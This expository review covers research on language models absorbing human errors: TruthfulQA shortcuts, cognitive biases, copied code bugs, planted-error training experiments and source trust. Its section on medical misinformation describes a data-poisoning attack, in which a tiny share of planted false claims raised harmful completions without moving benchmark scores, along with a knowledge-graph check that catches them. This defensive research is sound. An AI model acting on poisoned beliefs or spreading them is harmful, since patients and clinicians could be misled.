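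TruthfulQA now has a simpler format that gives only two options, the best correct answer and the best incorrect one, which removes both tricks. The revised file has 790 questions, because 27 of the originals had no suitable incorrect answer. Namjoo and colleagues report that recent models come close to the human baseline in this format. They also cite a public leaderboard on which the best score in May 2026 was only 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. That model is small, so the leaderboard probably reflects which developers submitted results more than how well the strongest systems do.

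Namjoo and colleagues then found a different weakness in the revised version. They described each answer with six numbers:

- the number of negative words
- whether it began with a negation
- the frequency of hedging words
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- the variety of its vocabulary

None of these features measures whether an answer is true. Yet a simple statistical classifier that used only them labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The number of negative words mattered most, and without it accuracy fell to 62.5%.

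Negation helps because the right answer to a question about a popular false belief often begins with "No", while the wrong one states the belief. For example, the correct answer to a question about coughing during a heart attack begins, "No, 'cough CPR' is ineffective". A model could therefore do fairly well by rejecting every popular belief, but it would then fail on those that are true.

To remove the cue, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the pair of answers that most strengthened the pattern, then restored any pairs they could without bringing the pattern back. On the remaining 476 pairs, the classifier was right only 52.2% of the time. They also wrote a test in which the false answers were longer and contained negations and hedges, while the true answers were bare positive statements. The six-feature classifier got every item wrong. They then trained classifiers on the internal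 representations of nine language models. One of these, based on Llama 3.2, was right 27% of the time after training on the full TruthfulQA and 45% after training on the cleaned version, but some of the others hardly changed.

These results show that training a model on TruthfulQA could teach it to look for negations instead of the truth, but not that language models normally use these cues to answer its questions. Fourteen open models ranked similarly on the cleaned questions and the full set, with a correlation of 0.915, although random subsets of the same size usually gave a slightly higher correlation. Most of those models were small or old, so the comparison is weak evidence about why the best models score highly.

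A score near the human level can't come from these six cues alone. But Namjoo and colleagues also cite a model with 4 billion parameters that other researchers trained to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it reached 83%. Part of that success could come from real knowledge, since anyone who knows some medicine can recognise the statement about cough CPR as true without reading the question. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a model can recognise well-known myths, but poor evidence that it has stopped repeating less famous ones. The two-option format also doesn't test what a model would write without being shown the correct answer.

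### Biased reasoning

People also make systematic errors in reasoning, which psychologists call cognitive biases. In the framing effect, a change of wording changes someone's choice. A patient might accept a treatment when a doctor says it has a 90% survival rate but reject it when the doctor says it has a 10% mortality rate. In anchoring, an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, many people would accept the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since things other than flowers also need water.

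A model could learn such habits from pretraining text or from the example answers in instruction tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these sources by swapping the instruction data between models. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and T5 (11 billion), on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They did this three times for each pairing, with different random seeds, and tested all the resulting models for 32 biases.

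Each test compares two versions of a prompt. In an anchoring test, the neutral version asks what share of a resource the model would allocate to some purpose. The other version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is positive when the model's answers shift in the direction people's usually do, and negative when they shift the other way.

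Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar scores than models trained on the same instructions, which is evidence against the instruction data having created the biases. The silhouette score, one measure of this similarity, compares how close each model is to its own group and to the other group. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. The score was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretrained base and 0.028 when they were grouped by instruction data.

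Both numbers are close to zero, so the groups overlapped heavily. On average, models with different bases were only about 12% farther apart than models with the same base. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%. Pretraining mattered more than instruction tuning, but most of the variation between models had other causes. Random seeds accounted for part of it, since some biases were strong in one training run and nearly absent in another that used the same data.

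The title's claim that pretraining "plants" biases also needs some care. On three biases that Itzhak and colleagues examined closely, the original base models scored between −0.03 and 0.09. Much larger scores appeared only after instruction tuning, and the two models' scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. On one measure of belief bias, T5's score rose to 0.50 while OLMo's fell to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and instruction tuning brings out. Base models may instead be so bad at answering test questions that their biases don't show.

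OLMo's negative score means that it showed the reverse of the human bias, which is hard to explain if models inherit biases by imitating people. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of human writing. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, and any of these differences could make models with the same base resemble each other. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two shared instruction datasets. Those two models are closer in design, which makes architecture a less likely explanation, but their developers kept the pretraining data private.

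To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Heavier instruction training might change the biases more. These models are also small and old by current standards, and none was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Such training rewards correct answers, so it could weaken belief bias in logic problems, but it is less clear why it would weaken anchoring in a budget question that has no correct answer.

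### Bugs that programmers have already fixed

Programmers usually store their code in a system that keeps every version of a file, which gives researchers a dated record of one person's mistake and its correction. Misconceptions and biases don't come with such a record. A researcher can find a line that someone later fixed, give a model the code that comes before it, and see whether the model writes the original bug or the fix.

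Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* for mistakes confined to a single statement, such as using the wrong variable or calling the wrong function. These bugs are easy to fix once found, but they can go unnoticed for months. The researchers started with 63,923 corrections from 1,000 popular Java projects. They removed duplicates and cases in which the programmer had changed other code at the same time, because such changes might have steered the model towards one version. This left 16,899 bugs.

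They tested Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and two families of open models, PolyCoder and CodeGen. A completion counted as the bug or the fix only if it contained the whole statement, ignoring spaces and line breaks. The last two rows of the table show what happened when the researchers inserted an automatically written comment before the line:

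| Model | Known bug | Known fix | Neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million parameters | 3,429 | 1,635 | 11,835 | 2.10 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex, larger version | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |
| Codex, with a comment based on the fix | 5,329 | 5,149 | 6,421 | 1.03 |
| Codex, with a comment based on the bug | 6,072 | 3,880 | 6,947 | 1.56 |

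Without comments, the larger Codex model wrote the known bug about twice as often as the known fix. In 60% of cases it wrote neither, and the researchers judged about 90% of a sample of these completions to be incorrect. The test included only lines that a programmer had got wrong. Such bugs occur about once in every 1,600 lines, so the results don't show how often Codex made mistakes on ordinary code.

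Jesse and colleagues couldn't check whether Codex had copied the bugs from its training data, because OpenAI hadn't released the data. Programmers had fixed all of the bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected the data in 2020 or later, so the researchers expected that if the data included these files at all, it most likely included the corrected versions. But old copies of a project can survive elsewhere on the web, so the data may have included both versions.

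Another possible explanation is that the code before the bug misled the programmer and the model in the same way. If a file mentions one variable ten times and a similar one once, both may write the more common name by mistake. Codex assigned similar probabilities to the bugs and the fixes it wrote, so the mistakes were apparently as natural to the model as the corrections. The bugs it reproduced had also lasted longer in the original projects, with a median of 265 recorded changes before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for the bugs it avoided. These bugs may therefore look right to people too, but a bug that lasts longer also has more time to spread to other copies of the code, so the difference fits the copying explanation as well.

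Adding a comment based on the corrected code more than doubled the number of fixes that Codex wrote, although such a comment may give away part of the answer. A comment based on the buggy code is a fairer test, and it still reduced the ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to 1.56. Jesse and colleagues suspect that comments make Codex draw on more reliable, well-documented code. If so, Codex was matching its output to the kind of programmer who seemed to have written the file. But misleading comments made PolyCoder and CodeGen write 13% to 19% more bugs per fix, so the effect was not general.

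### Do newer models copy bugs word for word?

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, applied the same idea to newer models and 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that researchers often use to test code-repair programs. In one example, a programmer needed to read two paths, p1 and p2, but wrote p1 both times. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. For comparison, the researchers also had the models complete lines of the same type with no known bug, from the same files where possible.

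| Model | Exact bug | Exact fix | Exact match on ordinary lines | Exact copies as a share of buggy completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 27.7% | 33.5% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 22.9% | 45.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 12.3% | 29.9% | 38.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 7.7% | 10.4% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 15.6% | 23.5% |
| CodeGen 350M | 4.8% | 5.5% | 16.7% | 17.9% |
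| Gemma 7B | 3.3% | 6.2% | 18.5% | 15.0% |

The last column shows exact copies of the old bug as a share of all completions that were closer to the bug than to the fix. Guo and colleagues report an average of 44.44% in their abstract, but the average calculated from the seven models' counts is about 37% with each model weighted equally, or 40% with all completions pooled.

Guo and colleagues call the exact matches memorization, but they inferred this from the matches alone because they had no access to most of the training data. A match on a single line is weak evidence of memorization because the text is so short. GPT-4o's results are the most suspicious. It exactly reproduced either the bug or the fix in 55.5% of cases but matched only 33.5% of the ordinary lines. A model that had memorized Defects4J itself might produce this pattern, because the collection contains each bug and its fix.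 But part of the gap exists because a completion can match either of two versions of a buggy line and only one version of an ordinary line.

Every model wrote the exact fix more often than the exact bug, except GPT-4o, which wrote the two almost equally often. Jesse and colleagues found the opposite. The two collections contain different bugs, and Defects4J is so widely used that its fixes may be unusually common in training data. The claim that models write known bugs twice as often as known fixes therefore doesn't hold for every model or every kind of bug.

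Guo and colleagues also report that correct and buggy completions were about equally common overall. This finding is weaker than it sounds because their totals include completions that exactly matched neither the bug nor the fix, which they classified by which of the two the text was more similar to. The two versions often differ by only a word or two, so when a model writes something else entirely, its closer resemblance to one of them may be little more than chance. Ten volunteers agreed with the classifications in about 84% of cases, but nobody ran the code to see whether it worked.

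The researchers then tried to reduce the errors by generating several completions and choosing one. They chose the completion most similar to the others, asked a language model to pick the best, or used a classifier trained to spot bugs. None of these methods helped much, and neither did changing the temperature. At temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6, between 49% and 55% of the GPT-3.5 completions that resembled either version were closer to the fix. Choosing the most similar completion may have helped little because the models consistently preferred the wrong line instead of making scattered errors, although the crude classification could also have hidden an improvement.

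Guo and colleagues repeated the test on bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers. They reported similar patterns. If models make the same mistakes as programmers whose code they haven't read, some of the shared bugs come from the difficulty of the task rather than from copying.

It is doubtful how far either study applies to current coding systems, because both mainly tested models that had to continue a file without planning, running the code or revising it. Guo and colleagues note that reasoning models perform well but take too long for instant code completion. Many programmers now give a whole task to an agent, a system that can edit several files, run tests and try again. Running tests should let the agent catch and fix a mistake like reading p1 twice if one of the tests uses two different paths. But Jesse and colleagues cite earlier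 work in which neither automatic code analysis nor routine testing detected these single-statement bugs, so an agent that relies on the same tests could miss them too. The studies show only that older models were likely to repeat certain human mistakes when they could not check their work.

### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

A mistake is easiest to trace when it is too strange for many people to have made it independently. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to make detailed images of small objects, but the "vegetative" version is an error that has appeared in around two dozen scientific papers.

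*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated accidents. The first happened when someone digitised 1950s articles from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in two columns. The software read straight across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. The second was probably a translation error. The phrase appeared in English in papers by Iranian scientists in 2017 and 2019, and the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

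To test whether language models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", and the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. After comparing what was publicly known about the models' training data, they concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

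The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Anyone can check the faulty text in the digitised articles, and the model outputs were observed directly. The translation slip is a very plausible inference from the spelling of two Persian words and the authors' nationality. The role of Common Crawl is also an inference, because nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-3's exact training text or retrain the model without the Common Crawl pages, and GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in size as well as in data.

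The test also used passages from the papers where the phrase began, so it shows that a model can reproduce the phrase, but not that the model would use it when a scientist asks for help describing methods. The phrase became more common in papers in the 2020s, possibly because authors used language models to write or translate their work. But some authors may have copied it from earlier papers or made the same translation error themselves, and readers can't tell the source from the phrase alone.

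## Training experiments with planted errors

Nobody outside OpenAI can check which web pages GPT-3 learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from. But researchers who write the training text themselves know every error in it, and they can train a second model on the same text without the errors. Any difference between the two models beyond the usual variation between training runs must come from the errors. Most of these experiments use small models and artificial text to keep the cost down.

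### Scattered errors and consistent ones

In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) asked whether a model trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions ends up favouring the correct ones. A program generated 5,000 mathematics problems covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one.

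Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on corpora with different kinds of planted errors. In one corpus the errors were random, so one solution might wrongly simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 and the next might contain an unrelated slip. In another the errors were coherent, with the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, used for every problem of a given type.

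Researchers usually test such models on pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong, and count how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. The largest model trained on random errors favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, which looks like strong evidence that training filters out mistakes.

But a model with no preference for the truth could do just as well. Suppose a problem has N possible errors, and a model learns that half of all solutions are wrong without learning which error belongs to which problem. It would give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. Krestnikov's problems had 12 possible errors on average, so each wrong solution would get about 0.04. The correct solution would have the higher probability in every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together had a probability of 0.5.

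Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every error that the program could have written for that problem:

corrected share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ))

A model that only matches the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise test | Random errors: corrected share | Coherent errors: corrected share |
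|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions had a modest advantage over random errors, 9 points above chance compared with 37 in the pairwise test. A second corpus, built differently, gave almost the same result (59.4%). The correct solutions had no advantage over errors that followed a coherent rule (48.8%). That figure is slightly below half because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, it was 49.3%.

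The smaller models could have had a small preference for correct answers despite their low scores. Small models put some probability on strings that never occurred in training, and all of it counts against the correct answer in the corrected share. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64% after training on text with no errors, while one with 86 million scored 99.7%.

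Krestnikov also had the models write solutions at temperature zero, where they always choose the most likely token. The largest model solved 52.8% of the problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on coherent ones. Low temperatures remove scattered errors but not shared ones, so this gap could arise even if the model assigned no extra probability to the correct answers.

Correct solutions kept their advantage when random errors were made more common. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched frequencies would have a corrected share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model's was 36.1%. When the errors were coherent, models favoured the more common solution. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The pairwise test is reliable for coherent errors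 because each problem has only one possible wrong solution.

The result for coherent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Random replacements can't be scored fairly this way, because each name could become any of thousands of others.

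### Why some errors survive

Consistent errors don't always survive. One of Krestnikov's false rules added a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and left the other steps correct. Although the rule applied everywhere, the correct solution's share was 55.6% in the largest model and above 50% at every model size. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

Another experiment tested whether it matters if a model can predict the error. It used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each false answer differed from the true product by one of a fixed set of amounts. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which amount to add, so a model could learn to predict the wrong answer. In another, the program chose the wrong answer at random. Krestnikov scored the models trained on each corpus against the same list of possible errors.

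The correct answer's share of the probability was 54.5% to 56.8% when the errors were random, 43.1% to 44.7% when they were predictable, and within one percentage point of 50% when they followed a single coherent rule. Predictable errors lowered the correct answer's share more than random ones did at every size tested.

The models still preferred the correct answer to the false one, even though the correct answer's share was below 50%. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the rule selected. Its share fell below half only because other wrong answers also had some probability, which could just mean the model was less sure of its arithmetic. This can't be settled because Krestnikov had deleted the models and saved only ratios of probabilities. The two corpora also contained different problems.

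The first version of the paper made a more ambitious argument. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and one correct rule takes less space to describe than a long list of unrelated mistakes. If models favour whatever is cheapest to describe, a more complicated falsehood should lose to the truth by a wider margin. Two experiments seemed to confirm this:

- **Adding false rules.** When the program chose between two false rules at random instead of always using one, pairwise accuracy jumped from 47% to 79%. The corrected share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%.
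- **Making one rule longer.** As a rule went from storing 1 number to storing 64, the correct answer's share against the single wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Against every answer the rule could have produced, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

In both cases, the models spread probability over more wrong answers, which made each one easier for the correct answer to beat. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the falsehood. He also withdrew earlier claims that models of every size favour correct answers and that coherent errors push them below chance. Compression is now only an interpretation of the results, despite the paper's title. The same problem could affect any study that uses a pairwise test and varies the number of possible errors.

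### Inferring who is writing

Krestnikov's mathematics corpora contained no clues about whether a solution came from a careful or careless writer, but web pages usually do. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models use these clues to learn to distinguish truth from falsehood without labels.

Under their persona hypothesis, writers who tend to be right share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these writers into a "truthful persona", infer from a passage whether such a writer wrote it, and continue accordingly. A model that matched the writer of the ten Australian documents would do this for one fact. Under the hypothesis, a model would do it across subjects, so signs of care in a sentence about vaccines would also affect its predictions about the weather.

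*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy corpus in which this kind of inference lowers the loss. Each example contains two statements about different subjects. Either both are true, or both contain answers drawn at random. If half the examples are true and there are 100 possible answers, a model can give the correct second answer a probability of only 50.5% without using the first statement. If the first statement is true and the model uses that fact, the probability can rise to 99%, which cuts the loss on a correct second answer from about 0.68 to 0.01.

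To look for personas in a real model, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA's questions to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model from Stanford. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true before Alpaca began writing it. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of cases it detected, reached about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable.

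The result fits the idea that the model infers a kind of writer from the question. The probe could also have been detecting false assumptions in the questions, or subjects on which Alpaca was weak. The probe beat chance in five of the six largest categories, so the subject alone doesn't explain its success.

Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on other questions about unrelated facts. The researchers judged 58% of its answers true, up from 32% before the training. Training on false answers instead cut the share to 7%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. They argue that the model must have learned to answer as a truthful writer would, since the facts it was trained on couldn't have helped with the test questions.

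Part of the improvement may instead come from the many true answers in TruthfulQA that begin with "No", which could have taught the model to contradict the question. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so untruthfulness generalized more clearly than truthfulness.

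The most direct test of the hypothesis used arithmetic with invented operators. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Simulated writers produced equations, each labelled with the writer's name, and a small model learned to predict them. In one version of the corpus, some writers nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each writer was right about some operators and wrong about others, so no group of writers was generally reliable.

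Joshi and colleagues left four writers' equations for one operator out of the training data and tested what the model predicted for them. When the corpus contained a reliable group, the model gave true answers for a writer who had been truthful about the other operators and false answers for one who had not. Without a reliable group, it gave false answers even for the most truthful writer, apparently because it followed the writer most similar to that one, who was wrong about the missing operator. Both corpora contained correct statements, but the model extended a writer's truthfulness to a new operator only when reliable writers formed a recognisable group.

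The model also seemed to compute both answers. Probes recovered the true result and the false one from its activations with 79% to 100% accuracy, whichever writer's name came first. For the results of unrelated operations, accuracy was below 50%. If large models work this way, post-training for truthfulness may only need to change which answer a model gives, as Joshi and colleagues suggest.

But the small model was told who was writing, whereas a real model has to infer this from the text. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that developers usually pretrain models on documents with no record of their source. A model must therefore distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. If so, it could treat a falsehood written in the style of an encyclopaedia as reliable.

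### Learning more from reliable sources

Joshi and colleagues' experiments looked at which answer a model gives. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a source's past reliability also affects how much a model learns from it later.

Researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions linking each string to a person, and each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. The first stage of training also included questions and answers about the people. The answers always agreed with the definitions under one tag and always contradicted those under the other, so the tags acted as a reliable and an unreliable source.

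In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings but no questions. A third of these definitions had the reliable tag, a third the unreliable one and a third a new tag. When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model answered better if the definition had come with the reliable tag than with the unreliable one. The training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them equally well as text but made less use of those with the unreliable tag when it answered questions.

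The difference was small but clear across 20 runs. It was larger when the tags were more reliable guides to the truth. It also grew with model size, and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. There was no effect when the researchers asked the model directly for a person's name and that name had come before the string in the definition.

In one result that doesn't fit the others, the model was asked directly for names and did better on definitions with the new tag, which had no record, than on those with the reliable tag, which had a perfect one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this. In a variant that combined the two training stages, the model did better with the reliable tag. The tags also differ from real sources, which are right about some things and wrong about others, and whose names don't appear in front of every sentence. The experiment shows that ordinary training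 can produce something like trust, but it is weak evidence that models treat newspapers and forums the same way.

### When false facts compete with known ones

None of these models had strong prior knowledge of the answers before training on the planted errors. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) instead planted false statements about facts that models had already learned, such as that the fastest animal is the tiger. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on statements about 52 questions, written in the styles of encyclopaedias, news reports, forums and social media. Each question had one true and one false answer, and the researchers varied how often the false one appeared in the text.

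| False statements in the new text | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, more than 55% of answers flipped whenever at least 50% of the statements were false, but the results show this only at 90% and above. Typically, 25% to 35% of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Among the rest, roughly a tenth were false when 10% of the statements were false, and between a third and a half were false when 50% were. These shares are close to the frequencies of false statements in the training data, which Krestnikov's models also matched when every error took the same form.

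These percentages come from a very unusual training text, which contained only statements about the 52 questions. They are weak evidence about a corpus in which 10% of all documents contain mistakes on different subjects. The narrow text also seems to have damaged the models in other ways. Early in training, a model's explanation for a false atomic number might be that helium has four protons. Later the model kept giving the false answer, but its explanations broke down into repetition.

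### The answer and the decision

A model that gives a false answer to a direct question won't necessarily use the falsehood elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* by training eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each chosen country. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on matching text that named the true capitals.

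They then used the models in a game with eight cards, each showing a city. One card shows a country's true capital, and another shows the false capital from training. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is among a given set of four cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The model never sees all eight cards together, and its training text contains no part of the game.

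| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False card chosen after true training | False card chosen after false training | Correct card chosen after true training | Correct card chosen after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
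| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

All eight models almost always preferred the false capital when they completed a sentence about it, but the false card's share rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The rule for choosing a card can correct one wrong answer, which hides some of the falsehood's effect. Even on single questions, the smallest model answered in line with the falsehood less than half the time. The direct questions resembled the training sentences, so the models may have learned little more than a new ending for those sentences.

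A direct question can overstate the harm from a planted falsehood, but it can also miss it. With 500 false statements for each country, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models still preferred the true capital in some cases, yet their decisions about those same countries shifted towards the false one. The false training had weakened their preference for the true capital without reversing it. Models also chose unrelated cards more often, which is why Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points while its choices of the false card rose by only 10.

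Further training on true statements could correct a model's facts without correcting its decisions. One Qwen model had first been trained on text in which false statements replaced the true ones. After the further training, it again preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but it chose the correct card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A copy that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same further training. When the false and true statements had appeared side by side, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, so the damage may depend heavily on how the false statements enter the text.

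Tian and Rizoiu also used a real human mistake. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The false posts made up less than 2% of the training text.

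Of 36 summaries and briefings about the fires generated by the models trained on the false posts, 15 contained the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, while others gave numbers such as 13 or 133, so searching the outputs for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

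Another test varied the number and the wording separately. When the training passages described "arrests for arson", about 60% of answers repeated the claim, even if the passages gave the correct number, 24. No answers repeated it when the passages correctly described charges, whichever number they gave. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only 12 answers, but the difference is large. A model can learn a human misreading of the facts and then add its own numbers.

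### Medical misinformation

A small amount of misinformation may also do harm in a full pretraining corpus. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical claims in a widely used training dataset. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false claims made up 0.001% of the training data, yet harmful completions increased by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

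Different denominators may explain why this result seems to conflict with *Layer of Truth*, where models mostly resisted a text with 10% false statements. The 10% is a share of the statements about the 52 questions, while the 0.001% in the medical study is a share of the entire dataset, or 3 million tokens in a corpus of 300 billion. If few other documents discuss a particular treatment, those tokens could be a large part of the training data about it. Whether a model learns a fact correctly probably depends on the balance of true and false statements about it.

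The unchanged benchmark scores are less surprising for the same reason, since a general test contains few questions on the affected subjects. Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking a model's medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. According to the review, this check caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful.

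Honest mistakes by doctors and patients are likely to be more varied than the planted misinformation, and Krestnikov's results suggest that scattered errors would do less harm. But where many people share a medical misconception, the training text may look much as it would if someone had planted the misconception.

### Applying the results to large models

The effect of model size differed between experiments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found more learned trust in larger models. In Tian and Rizoiu's game, the increase in false choices shrank from 14.4 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 3.1 in the 3-billion-parameter version, but it was 10.3 points in the larger Gemma model. Krestnikov's results also varied with architecture. Against random errors, the correct answer's share was 56.8% in a 418-million-parameter model based on Qwen3, but only 51.2% in a model of about the same size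 based on GPT-2. None of these trends is consistent enough to estimate the size of an effect in a commercial model.

The finding about coherent errors is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the loss as well as from the experiments. If a true answer and a single false one are equally common in contexts that a model can't tell apart, the loss at any scale is lowest when the model gives them equal probabilities.

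Real falsehoods are rarely so evenly matched with the truth. For example, a page that names Sydney as Australia's capital conflicts with maps and with pages about Parliament. Krestnikov tested something similar by adding checks that depended on the correct result to the mathematics problems. Pairwise accuracy against a coherent false rule rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest model and from 51% to 61% in the largest. Krestnikov didn't calculate the corrected share for this experiment, so part of the increase may come from the test itself. If the effect is real, models should learn a widely shared false belief most easily when little else in the corpus depends on whether it is true.

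Most of the experiments also omit the post-training that a commercial assistant receives after pretraining. Tian and Rizoiu included instruction-tuned models, but they added the falsehoods after the instruction tuning. A commercial model learns most human mistakes before instruction tuning, and later training could teach it to give a different answer.

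## Originality and sameness in creative tasks

Planted errors are easy to count because researchers know the right answer, but a story or a metaphor has no right answer to check against. Researchers can instead measure an output's originality by comparing it with the prompt or with what readers expect. They can measure variety by comparing many outputs with each other.

The two measurements can give opposite results. If a thousand people ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time and 900 of them get a glacier, the answers as a group have little variety. A reader might still think the glacier original, because no single reader can tell that the others got the same metaphor.

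### How researchers score a single answer

Psychologists use short standard tasks to measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. In the alternative uses test, a person lists unusual uses for an everyday object, such as using a book as a doorstop, a fly swatter or kindling. In the divergent association task, a person writes down ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible. In forward flow, a person writes the first word that a starting word brings to mind, then the word that one brings to mind, and so on for up to 20 words. In an example from Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, "fire" leads through "candle", "wax", "comb" and "bee" to "zebra".

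People used to score the alternative uses test by hand, which took a long time. Programs now often do it with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meanings. The usual measure is the cosine distance between two embeddings, a and b:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

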